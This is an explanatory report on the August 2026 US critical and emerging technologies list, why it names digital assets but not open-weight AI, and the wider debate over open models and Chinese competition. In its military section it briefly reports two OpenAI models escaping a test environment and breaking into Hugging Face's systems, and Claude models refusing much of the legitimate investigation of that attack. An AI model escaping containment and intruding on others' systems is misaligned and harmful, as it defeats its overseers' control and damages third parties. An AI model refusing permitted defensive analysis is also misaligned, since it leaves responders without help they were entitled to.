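# The August 2026 US critical technologies list: digital assets included, open-weight AI not named

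## The August 2026 strategy, its list and the terms used

On 17 August 2026 the White House released its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), a 24-page plan for steering American research and development toward national security. Most of the plan's pages deal with military technology, research funding and protection against foreign theft. Appendix A separately updates the critical and emerging technologies (CET) list, which the White House began in 2020. The list sets out the technology areas the White House judges critical, or potentially critical, to US national security. The 2026 list has 14 areas, each with a handful of subfields as examples.

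Within three days reporters had found a contrast in it. Among the subfields is "distributed ledger technologies and digital assets", the field that includes Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. No subfield mentions open-weight AI, that is, AI models that anyone may download and run on their own machines. (AI as such is very much on the list, as an area with 12 subfields. What has no entry is one way of releasing it.)

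The pairing caught on because both subjects were already political that month. The administration had praised open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which credited them with "geostrategic value", as quoted by FedScoop. A year later its position was less clear. In early August 2026 the White House was discussing an unpublished framework with AI companies for testing the hacking abilities of AI models before release, and it planned to keep the framework private. Tech Brew reported that the framework covered only closed models, which developers keep on their own or a partner's servers, and that the White House had not commented on the exclusion of open models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering including them.

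The Commerce Department had weighed using its trade blacklist, the Entity List, against Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported on 27 July, in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*, that the alliance wanted to strengthen support for continued access to open models.

Digital assets were already on the 2024 version of the list, from President Biden's time, as Ledger Insights' *White House tech policy unit deems DLT, digital assets vital* noted when it came out. This weakens the case for reading the 2026 list as a record of who had influence at the White House, though crypto did have the president's visible backing. *Trump crypto meeting signals US 'not going to slow down'* (Revell, 2026) reported that Trump hosted industry leaders at the White House on 20 August to discuss the CLARITY Act, a bill on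 how two federal financial regulators should oversee digital-asset markets. The crypto headline about the list appeared the same day, which made the list easy to read that way.

### Who wrote the strategy, and why

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which also issues the CET list, produced the strategy because section 10612 of the CHIPS and Science Act requires it. The act is the 2022 law that also funds American chip factories. An administration sets out its foreign-policy and defense aims in a National Security Strategy. Within 90 days of each one, the president, acting through OSTP's director, must send Congress a review of how well American science and technology support that strategy and a plan to improve them (U.S. Code, 2023). OSTP must coordinate the work with the National Security Council and several other bodies.

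The administration released its National Security Strategy on 4 December 2025, according to *Trump Administration Releases 2025 National Security Strategy* (Pompilio, 2025). The 90-day deadline therefore fell around 4 March 2026, and the science strategy came more than five months late. The duty lapses on 9 August 2027, so OSTP will have to produce a successor under this law only if Congress extends the duty or the administration issues another National Security Strategy before then.

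Congress also asked, "to the extent practicable", for objectives, metrics and milestones for each agency. The published strategy has no such agency-by-agency schedule. It is mostly a statement of priorities, often phrased as what agencies "should" do. Section 10612 also does not mention the CET list. Its closest provision is for a technology annex, possibly classified, to the companion review. Updating the list in an appendix to the strategy was therefore OSTP's choice, or at least not something this section spells out.

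Before 2026, the White House had last issued a document with this title in 1995, under the Clinton administration, according to Willrich (2026) in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, written for the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Administrations in between put similar material in the National Security Strategy or separate memos.

OSTP arranged the strategy under four "pillars". The first, on where to compete, ranks undersea warfare, space, and military AI and autonomy above a dozen supporting technologies such as semiconductors, hypersonics and directed energy. The second covers resilience, which here means relying less on vulnerable supply chains and leading in fields whose military consequences nobody can yet predict, such as artificial general intelligence. The third calls for faster contracting, lighter regulation and more tolerance for experiments that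 fail. The fourth covers protection through vetting of research proposals, screening of foreign investment, and export controls.

Appendix A lists 14 areas, which are the dozen supporting technologies from the first pillar plus biotechnology and quantum information. The 2024 list had 18, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. Digital assets appear only in the appendix and are not discussed in any of the four pillars.

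### How the omission became a story

The best evidence available for the release date is a post on X from 17 August, in which OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, presented the strategy. MeriTalk, which covers government IT, quotes the post and gives the same date. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, the first story from the federal-technology news site Nextgov, reports that the document came out "on Monday", which was the 17th. Willrich gives 18 August. The document itself carries only the month, and the White House page of OSTP news has no entries between 22 July and 2 September.

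Hardly any of the early coverage discussed open-weight AI. Nextgov led with research security and a line about attracting foreign talent that seemed to depart from earlier administration policy. In the Washington Times, Gertz (2026) focused on submarines in *White House Tech Strategy Lists Navy Submarines As Top Priority*. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* described the technology ranking tier by tier without mentioning open weights or digital assets. Tom's Hardware's headline about what had been removed, *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*, didn't mention open-weight AI either.

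The complaint came from Patrick Tucker, science and technology editor of Defense One, a military-affairs site and sister title of Nextgov. In *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military*, published on 19 August, Tucker (2026) wrote that the strategy had useful provisions on innovation but, in the line under the headline, accused it of "a glaring omission". Nextgov also ran the piece, which is why later accounts credit the argument to Nextgov.

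The crypto headline followed on 20 August, from the technology news site The Next Web. The page title was "The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI", but the headline on the page, *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, did not mention crypto. The Next Web reports that Tucker thinks the White House sided with a few well-connected AI companies over cheaper alternatives. The article adds a caveat that the page title lacks: OSTP describes the subfields as illustrations and still has to produce a more detailed plan for AI, so open-weight AI may not have been left out deliberately. The article also miscounts the areas as 15.

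Tucker drew on *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay in the journal Just Security by Michael Schiffer, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress. Schiffer (2026) argued that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. The essay came out on 18 August, a day after the strategy, but according to The Next Web it never mentions the strategy. Schiffer was writing about American technology policy in general, and Tucker applied his argument to the list.

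### Open, closed and foundation models

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine how it turns input into output. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After that, the weights can stay fixed. To answer a question, a computer converts the words into numbers, puts those through a long series of calculations with the weights, and converts the result back into words. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help, so arguments about access to AI often become arguments about who holds that file.

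The developer of a closed model keeps the file. For example, customers of Claude Fable, from the American company Anthropic, send requests over the internet to servers that Anthropic or a partner runs, and get answers back. The developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, or withdraw the model. Customers cannot take the model and rebuild it for their own purposes, a limitation that Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described as a problem for countries that want control over vital technology.

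The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Many of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are open-weight. A user can download one, run it on a private computer with no connection to Alibaba, and train it further on specialized data. This appeals to armed forces because classified and disconnected systems cannot connect to a commercial service, as War on the Rocks pointed out a week before the strategy appeared. Outsiders can also inspect the model directly. Microsoft (2026), in a letter supporting open weights, said that closed models, by contrast, can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. However, once people have copied an open-weight model's file, the developer cannot recall it or control what they do with it.

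"Open-source" is, in principle, a stricter term than "open-weight". Programmers have long used it for software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. For an AI model, the rough equivalent is to publish the weights along with the training code and the training data, or a good description of the data, so that others can study how the developer made the model and try to reproduce it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has released its Olmo models in this way. Few big developers release this much, and in everyday use people treat the two terms as interchangeable. Chatham House, for instance, calls Qwen open-source. The dispute over the CET list is about published weights, whichever term a writer uses.

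A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software. The term describes what a model is for, regardless of who may download it, so it covers both Claude Fable and Qwen. The 2026 list has an entry for "foundation models", and an open-weight one would seem to fall under it.

### Ledgers, tokens and coins

A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep in sync without a central keeper. Congress defines the term in the U.S. Code, directly after the section that requires the strategy. Under that definition, each participating computer, or node, stores all or part of the ledger, and the nodes synchronize their copies. New data can be added only through an agreed procedure called a consensus mechanism. The ledger may be open to the public or restricted to a chosen group. In the same passage, Congress told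 OSTP to develop a national research strategy for the technology, so the office had a reason to consider ledgers apart from any enthusiasm for crypto.

A blockchain is a distributed ledger that stores entries in batches, each containing a short digital fingerprint of the batch before it. If someone altered an old entry, the fingerprint of its batch would no longer match the one stored in the next batch, and the other computers on the network could detect the tampering.

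Digital assets are tokens of value that people record on such ledgers. Cryptocurrencies are the most familiar kind, and Bitcoin is the best known of them. Its price changes a lot, which makes it awkward to use as everyday money. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer ties its price to something steadier, such as the US dollar or US bonds. Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, on 18 July 2025 (Schwartz, 2025, *White House crypto report hails achievements, but offers no details*).

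As a headline word, "crypto" fits only part of the list's entry. For example, a group of companies could keep shipping records on a distributed ledger without ever issuing a coin. The word "cryptocurrency" does not appear in the strategy.

### What people disagree about

Tucker's complaint combines several separate disagreements. Calling the omission a mistake assumes that open-weight AI should be a security priority, which people who fear what hostile users might do with a powerful downloadable model may reject. It is also unclear whether anyone at OSTP decided to leave it out or whether the drafters thought "foundation models" covered it. A person could oppose listing digital assets without having any view about AI. Another question is what being on the list does for a technology. If it brings no money, rules or attention from agencies, the rest of the argument is mostly about symbolism.

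## What the list says about AI and digital assets, compared with earlier lists

The White House strategy's three-page Appendix A lists 14 areas. The Next Web counted 15, which matches neither the appendix nor the table after it, where OSTP maps the same areas to military and homeland-defense needs. The 15 may come from adding the three top priorities and 12 enabling technologies in the strategy's first pillar, but that is a guess.

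The areas are advanced manufacturing and materials; AI and autonomy; biotechnology; communications and networking; directed energy; future computing; hypersonics and advanced missiles; information management and cybersecurity; nuclear energy; positioning, navigation and timing; quantum information; semiconductors and microelectronics; sensing and signature management (detecting things, and avoiding detection); and space. They are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate rank. Together they have 87 subfields. AI and autonomy has the most, with 12, and directed energy has three.

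### The 12 AI subfields

OSTP merged AI with autonomous systems in this edition, so the area stretches from chatbots to drones. The subfields, in the appendix's order, are:

- Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion. This is software that interprets images, sound or radar. Sensor fusion means combining readings from several instruments into one picture.
- Planning, reasoning, and decision-making.
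- Robotics and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine.
- Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. "World systems" presumably means world models, which, by the definition in *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, form a compact representation of an environment and predict how it may change.
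- Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence: many AI programs or drones working together, in a swarm usually without a central controller.
- Autonomous systems for surface, air, maritime, space, and cyber domains.
- Autonomous command and control: software that takes over part of the work of directing forces.
- Autonomous agent identification and authentication. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, and a network needs some way to establish which agent is acting and whether it is genuine. The federal standards institute set out the practical questions in a concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). They include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task, and how to issue and revoke its keys.
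- Interpretability and control: working out what happens inside a model, and keeping its behavior within limits.
- Adversarial robustness and AI security: making systems hard to fool with doctored inputs, and protecting them from tampering.
- Techniques to enable next-generation AI systems, such as continual learning. This means that a system goes on learning as its tasks change, including after release. The central obstacle, according to Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task sharply worsens performance on old ones.
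- Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning: for example, training one model across several hospitals without gathering their patients' records in one place.

An open-weight model fits most naturally under the foundation-model entry, which sets no condition about who may download a model. The words after "including" group models by what they handle. No entry in the area groups them by how the developer releases them, what they cost or what the license allows, so closed models have no entry of their own either.

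A few other subfields include work that is easier with access to a model's weights. Interpretability is the clearest case, because researchers need the weights to trace the calculations inside a model. Outside the developers' own staff and partners, this work therefore depends heavily on open-weight models. Continual learning is a less clear case. The classical methods that Hou and colleagues review adjust the weights, which a customer of a closed model can't do directly. But their survey also covers newer methods that store what a system has learned in a memory or skill library outside the model, and those can work without access to the weights.

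The list also includes "edge computing and devices for tactical environments" under future computing. Edge computing means processing data close to where it arises, such as on a vehicle. A model that runs on a vehicle with no network connection needs its weights on board, although a developer could license a closed model for this use without publishing the weights. OSTP draws none of these connections in the appendix, though a reader could infer that open weights would help with several listed technologies.

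The Next Web also reported that the word "open" appears five times in the strategy and never describes a model. That is correct if "openness" is included, since OSTP uses "open" four times and "openness" once. All five uses are in the fourth pillar, which is about protecting American technology. Three concern research and two concern investment. In two of the five, OSTP says that foreign governments or adversaries exploit American openness. The terms "open-source" and "open-weight" do not appear.

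### The digital-asset entry

The full wording is "Distributed ledger technologies and digital assets". It is the third of eight subfields under information management and cybersecurity, between "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities" and "Digital identity technologies and biometrics". The other five are data management, computing supply chain security, network security, post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) and the protection of industrial control systems.

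OSTP does not explain what work on ledgers or tokens it has in mind, or which security problem they would solve. The words "cryptocurrency", "blockchain", "Bitcoin" and "stablecoin" do not appear in the strategy, and "crypto" appears only as part of "cryptography". The area that includes digital assets is one of the 12 enabling technologies in the first pillar, but most of its subfields are about keeping data and networks secure, and nothing in the pillar suggests that the area was included because of digital assets.

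### Four lists side by side

The White House has published four versions of the list, two under Trump and two under Biden. The last column of the table covers the whole document in which each list appeared.

| Version | Areas | Ledgers and digital assets | Foundation models | Uses of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 (Trump) | 20, without subfields | "Distributed Ledger Technologies" is an area of its own; no digital assets | None; AI is a single line | Three: values, the international order, scientific norms |
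| February 2022 (Biden) | 19 | Ledgers, digital assets and digital payments are three of the four subfields of "Financial Technologies" | None among seven AI subfields | None |
| February 2024 (Biden) | 18 | The same three subfields, now under data privacy, data security and cybersecurity | One of 10 AI subfields, with generative AI as another | One: a "free, open, secure, and prosperous world" |
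| August 2026 (Trump) | 14 | One combined subfield under information management and cybersecurity; no payments | One of 12 AI subfields, now including large language and multimodal systems | Four, plus "openness": research and investment |

(The 2022 count includes "Networked Sensors and Sensing", which has no subfields and looks like a leftover, since another area on the same list covers networked sensing. Without it there would be 18.)

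None of the four documents mentions open-weight models, open-source AI or open-source software of any kind.

The first list was a one-page annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). It contained 20 areas that federal departments and agencies had put forward as priorities for their missions. Under the strategy, the United States would lead in some technologies, be an equal partner of its allies in others, and only manage the risks of a third group. The strategy did not sort the 20 areas into these groups, so the annex listed distributed ledgers and AI without ranking one above the other.

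CoinDesk (2020), a digital-asset news site, reported the entry on the day the strategy came out and remarked that the document lacked hard numbers and a concrete roadmap. Crypto's underlying technology being officially critical to national security was therefore already a headline almost six years before The Next Web's article.

The closest the 2020 text comes to mentioning open software is a complaint that Russia was demanding to see companies' source code before they could sell their products there. That passage treats source code as something to protect.

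The 2020 annex called for yearly updates, but the next version came 16 months later, from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across agencies. That version, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022), moved distributed ledgers from their own area into "Financial Technologies", where they became a subfield together with digital assets, digital payments and digital identity. A law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *Biden Administration Updates List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2022), counted financial technology among the new areas, although the 2020 list had already included distributed ledgers. Digital assets were new, so the part of the 2026 entry that most plainly covers cryptocurrencies dates from the Biden administration.

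The seven AI subfields on the 2022 list were mostly broad methods and abilities, such as "machine learning", "deep learning" and "planning, reasoning, and decision making". The list came out nine months before ChatGPT and did not yet include foundation models, so the lack of an entry for open models means very little.

The 2024 list is a better test because open release was a familiar practice by then. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, and the list came out on 12 February 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *White House Releases Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List*. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), the AI area grew to 10 subfields, including "Foundation models" and, separately, "Generative AI systems, multimodal and large language models". Neither entry mentions weights or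 release.

The same edition dropped "Financial Technologies" as an area and moved its subfields into a new one, "Data Privacy, Data Security, and Cybersecurity Technologies". Ledger Insights, which covers business use of ledgers, described digital assets as "buried" there. In 2026, OSTP shortened the area's title, combined ledgers and digital assets into one subfield, and dropped digital payments.

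### What else OSTP changed in 2026

The digital assets entry shrank as part of a broader reduction, in which OSTP cut the total number of subfields by more than a quarter from roughly 120 in 2024. It condensed foundation models in a similar way, merging the 2024 AI subfields for foundation models and generative systems into one entry that also covers world systems. The AI area now has 12 subfields, up from 10, but it includes autonomous systems and robotics, which was a separate area with six subfields in 2024. The combined total therefore fell from 16 to 12.

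Much of the AI wording is new. The list no longer has separate entries for "machine learning", "deep learning" and "reinforcement learning", perhaps because these terms now describe nearly the whole field. It also drops synthetic data, which is artificial data for training and testing models. CADE pointed to the greater emphasis on interpretability, control, robustness and security. However, two 2024 entries were removed, one for AI assurance and assessment and one for technologies that improve "AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use". Of those four aims, only security still appears by name in the AI area.

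The list went from 18 areas to 14 through two mergers and two removals. OSTP merged AI with autonomy and manufacturing with materials. It removed gas turbine engines, which Tom's Hardware reported have no successor on the list, and broke up human-machine interfaces. The clean energy area became nuclear energy and lost renewable generation, batteries and grid integration. OSTP also dropped advanced cloud services and data centers from the computing area. Tom's Hardware counted high-performance data storage among the deletions too, but storage partly survives because "data management, including storage and security" now appears under information management.

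The additions since 2024 include integrated photonics (chips that carry signals as light), high-entropy alloys (metals made from several elements in similar amounts) and "hardened operating systems for consumer use". OSTP also restored post-quantum cryptography, which the 2022 list had under quantum technologies and the 2024 list left out, and placed it under cybersecurity.

Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine, were The Next Web's other example of a technology the White House considered critical while passing over open-weight AI. The 2022 list included them under human-machine interfaces. The 2024 list replaced them with the broader term "neurotechnologies", and the 2026 list includes both terms, in different areas. Both of the article's examples were therefore technologies that a previous administration had already listed.

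### An inherited entry and a missing one

The 2024 list had three subfields on ledgers, digital assets and payments, and the 2026 list has one. Neither list has an entry for open-weight AI. This counts against the popular reading that the 2026 list added crypto and removed open-weight AI.

OSTP kept digital assets on the 2026 list while removing dozens of subfields and tightening the definition. The 2022 and 2024 lists covered technologies "potentially significant" to national security, while the 2026 list covers those that "are or may become critically important", which OSTP says is narrower than listing everything relevant or even important. Digital assets stayed on under that stricter wording, but batteries did not. The list doesn't show whether OSTP deliberately endorsed digital assets or just left an old entry in place. The 2022 and 2024 documents describe an interagency process with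 experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices, but the 2026 strategy doesn't explain how OSTP compiled the appendix or who argued for which entry.

The wording of older lists also suggests an innocent reason for leaving out open weights. The 2022 list concentrates, where possible, on core technologies "rather than on technology application areas or performance characteristics", and it deliberately leaves out supporting conditions such as accessible data and good testing facilities. A developer publishes a model's weights after building it, so on that principle open weights wouldn't need an entry. The 2024 list keeps the focus on core technologies but includes some references to supporting ones.

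This explanation is weaker for 2026. OSTP no longer states the principle, and several entries on the 2026 list specify a use or quality as well as a technology, such as operating systems "for consumer use", edge devices "for tactical environments" and "cost-effective" space launch. An entry for foundation models "including open-weight models" would have fitted this pattern.

OSTP also had more reason to consider open-weight AI than in 2024, since the administration's AI Action Plan had praised open models a year earlier. When it rewrote the 2024 list's AI area, it added agent identification and continual learning but nothing about open weights.

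## The case that leaving out open-weight AI is a strategic mistake

Tucker thinks OSTP should have used its rewrite of the AI area to add open-weight models. The argument for doing so, much of which comes from Schiffer, goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the world can't afford to train a leading AI model and will build on models it can download.
2. Whoever supplies those models gains influence over technical standards and security.
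3. Chinese developers now supply the most used ones.
4. An American technology strategy should therefore name open-weight AI as a priority.

Schiffer argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and that many can't afford to depend entirely on paid ones. They will adapt open models to local languages and laws and build them into public services and products. The country that supplies those models will earn the commercial returns and have lasting influence over "security, standards, interoperability, and trust".

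More broadly, Schiffer criticizes the American habit of trying to stay ahead by controlling what other countries can buy, above all advanced chips. He thinks export controls still hinder other countries in some fields, such as chipmaking equipment, and can gain the US time. But he doubts that they can determine who leads in AI when anyone can download a good model. His immediate concern was a proposal to restrict American developers from publishing the weights of their most advanced models. He thinks this probably wouldn't slow China, and it would push developers elsewhere toward Chinese models.

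Schiffer argues against restricting American releases of open models, but leaving a technology off a list doesn't restrict it. Schiffer wasn't writing about the strategy and doesn't ask for open-weight AI to be listed. Tucker added the argument that a government with so much at stake in open models should say so in its strategy for security technology.

Tucker alleges that the White House favored a few well-connected AI companies. According to The Next Web, he also objects to how much energy those companies' approach uses and thinks researchers are turning to cheaper approaches. A Royal Australian Air Force study page summarizes critics' military argument that focusing on large foundation models may crowd out other approaches, make armed forces less flexible and help China compete.

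The strategy's reasoning about weapons gives this argument some support. OSTP wants large numbers of "lower-cost (and sometimes lower-tech or attritable) platforms", where "attritable" means cheap enough to lose. If that reasoning holds for drones, it might also apply to the software that flies them.

### Where the download figures come from

Schiffer gives two figures for China's lead. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models, and people had adapted Alibaba's Qwen family into more than 200,000 other models. He adds that downloads don't by themselves translate into products, revenue or use inside companies.

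Both figures come from a report by Hugging Face (2026) on its own data, published on 17 March, five months before Schiffer used them. The 41% was the largest share of any country. However, the same report attributes about half of all downloads over four years to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, so national shares depend heavily on how one counts those models. Hugging Face also counted a little over 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, and the total passes 200,000 only if it includes every model with a Qwen tag.

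The 41% also can't be read directly as a share of the world's AI use, because automated systems repeatedly download small models and inflate the counts. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while the largest open models have more than 100 billion. Models as small as the median often do jobs such as search and tagging, so a country could lead in downloads without supplying many chatbots or AI agents.

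Newer figures support the same conclusion, though some call for caution. On 15 August, two days before the strategy came out, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's models had passed three billion downloads in six months. The article compared this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, both from Hugging Face. It doesn't say where Alibaba's downloads were counted, so the figures may not be comparable.

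Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 on the Hugging Face site, about half as many. The same report lists 82,506 for Google, and its 2.6 to 1 ratio of Qwen to Meta derivatives implies about 58,000 for Meta. Even on the lower count, Qwen has more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

Evidence of actual use is scarcer. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, tracks how much text each model processes. The three most used in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its users probably care more about price than most customers do.

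*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of research papers on language models, bears more directly on Tucker's remark about researchers. Among papers that used a single model family, 22% used Qwen, 1.9% used Google's open Gemma and 0.7% used OpenAI's open GPT-OSS. Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices. Qwen alone accounted for about half of those choices, which implies that about 44% of these papers used an open-weight model. The open-weight share was higher, at 59.3%, in papers that used several families, but such papers often include a model only for comparison.

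Chinese developers therefore supply the most used open models by any measure. It is less clear that most of the world will build on open models. Researchers have more reason than most to want the weights, yet those who used only one model family chose a closed one slightly more often than an open one.

### The July letter and its signatories

American companies made a commercial version of this case just over three weeks before the strategy appeared. Their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July. Its 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face.

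The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many military systems. They argue that open models let small organizations use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, create competition, and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

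The letter asks policymakers for computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks them to treat distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, and to address unlawful copying through narrower rules. It doesn't mention the CET list or, as an August essay in Just Security pointed out, China. The essay, whose author had written a report on Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, opposed both a ban on Chinese models and indifference to their risks.

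The signatories' business interests explain some of their enthusiasm. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. They made chips and servers, rented out computers, sold business software and security, or invested in startups. Free models help nearly all of these businesses. Anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it, and a startup that spends less on AI is a better investment. The letter could still be right, but its signatories would have had a business reason to write it even if China had no AI industry.

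OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's signatories on 24 July, and The Next Web still described the industry as split along those lines in August. A later copy of the letter on Microsoft's site has more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Now that OpenAI and Google have signed, the letter no longer separates companies that sell closed models from those that don't. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

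Tucker's charge of favoritism is hard to sustain in its simple form, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir are among the best-connected companies and they want open weights. The administration's other decisions that month don't fit the charge very well either. Its framework for testing models before release covered only closed models, which Tech Brew suggested might encourage American companies to build more open ones. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had said the administration was "extremely interested" in building up American open-source AI.

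Tucker's complaint about energy confuses open-weight models with small ones. A model's power use depends mostly on its size and on how much work people give it, and publishing the weights changes neither. Some open-weight models are huge. But open release does make it easy to pick a small model for a small job, and the download figures suggest that many users do. The energy argument would be stronger if the complaint were that OSTP overlooked small, cheap models.

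### What the House committee chairs found

The best evidence about use inside American companies came three months after the strategy, on 20 November, when the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation begun in April. Their announcement, Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), states that the committees also looked at whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

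They concluded that this is largely the position. Low prices, easy customization and good performance are drawing both startups and very large companies to Chinese open-weight models, as Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarized the findings. The committees examined three companies in detail, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) has the particulars:

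- Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model of its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer worked it out.
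- DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs each.

These cases are deployments in well-known products, so they supply some of what Schiffer said was missing. But three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees themselves called them illustrative. As broader evidence, the chairs cited a 41% share of downloads over the past year, apparently the same figure Hugging Face published in March.

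The chairs treat this use as a danger. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares it to the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

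But the chairs' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They want an American open-weight initiative, and they urged President Trump to give developers of such models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products. The chairs, both Republican hawks on China, agree on this with Schiffer, a fellow at a center-left think tank. They disagree with him about how much China relies on copying. Schiffer thinks Chinese industry depends less and less on borrowing and reverse-engineering. The chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress in AI to distillation of American models, and cite an assessment by US agencies that six leading Chinese developers did this on an industrial scale.

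If the chairs are right about distillation, part of China's lead in open models depends on access to closed American models, and protecting those better might narrow the lead. That would strengthen the case for the controls Schiffer considers overrated. The two explanations can both be partly true.

Other groups oppose the restrictions but share the goal. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that bans on Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Its example is electric cars, where steep tariffs on Chinese vehicles left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere.

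### Whether armed forces need open weights

Because the list is about national security, the argument has to include a military or security benefit as well as a commercial one. The benefit usually cited is use without a network connection. Brookings points out that a drone may not have time to send data to a distant server and wait for a response, and that connections fail. An open-weight model can run on the device itself.

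A closed model can also run locally if the developer licenses it for that use. An army that expects to lose its connection needs a local copy of a model, but that doesn't require letting everyone else download it.

Research on what field units lack doesn't settle the matter either. Jake Steckler of the research organization GovAI published a paper with the Carnegie Endowment on 10 August about computing in the field. According to The Next Web, he found that Ukraine's mix of Western cloud services, domestic data centers and computers near the front was "already straining" as the country used more AI for targeting and coordination. He calls for funding to go first to places where forces can't reach the cloud. He also found that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on devices in the field than their laboratory versions do.

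Steckler writes about hardware and connections, not open weights, and a small processor limits a model whoever owns the weights. Funding for hardware was also uncertain, because Congress had not approved the $4.2 billion the Pentagon had requested for AI infrastructure under its own control. Open weights matter indirectly, because engineers often compress a model to fit a small device by storing its weights less precisely. Anyone can try this with an open-weight model, and Hugging Face describes a community of individuals and small groups who do little else. With a closed model, the army has to wait for the supplier to do it or negotiate permission.

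Not depending on a supplier is a better argument for open-weight AI than being able to run it offline, and Brookings gives a good example. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. The staff then switched to an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it helped them work out what had happened.

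The example shows the value of having a model at hand when a supplier's rules turn out not to fit an emergency. It doesn't prove that open release is necessary, because a military customer could negotiate looser safeguards in advance. The example also shows how an American label can hide a model's Chinese origin, which is one of the House chairs' worries.

For the Pentagon, though, a Chinese model may be no use. If the government adopts the chairs' proposed bar, federal agencies will mostly have to choose among open models from the United States and friendly countries. American options include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines, according to Reuters. But in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The military case for a government push is strongest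 here, since the armed forces can't simply use the best open models on the market.

### How much leverage a downloaded model gives

A Chinese company has little direct control over an American one that has already downloaded its model. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, so Alibaba can't switch them off or raise the price. The committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

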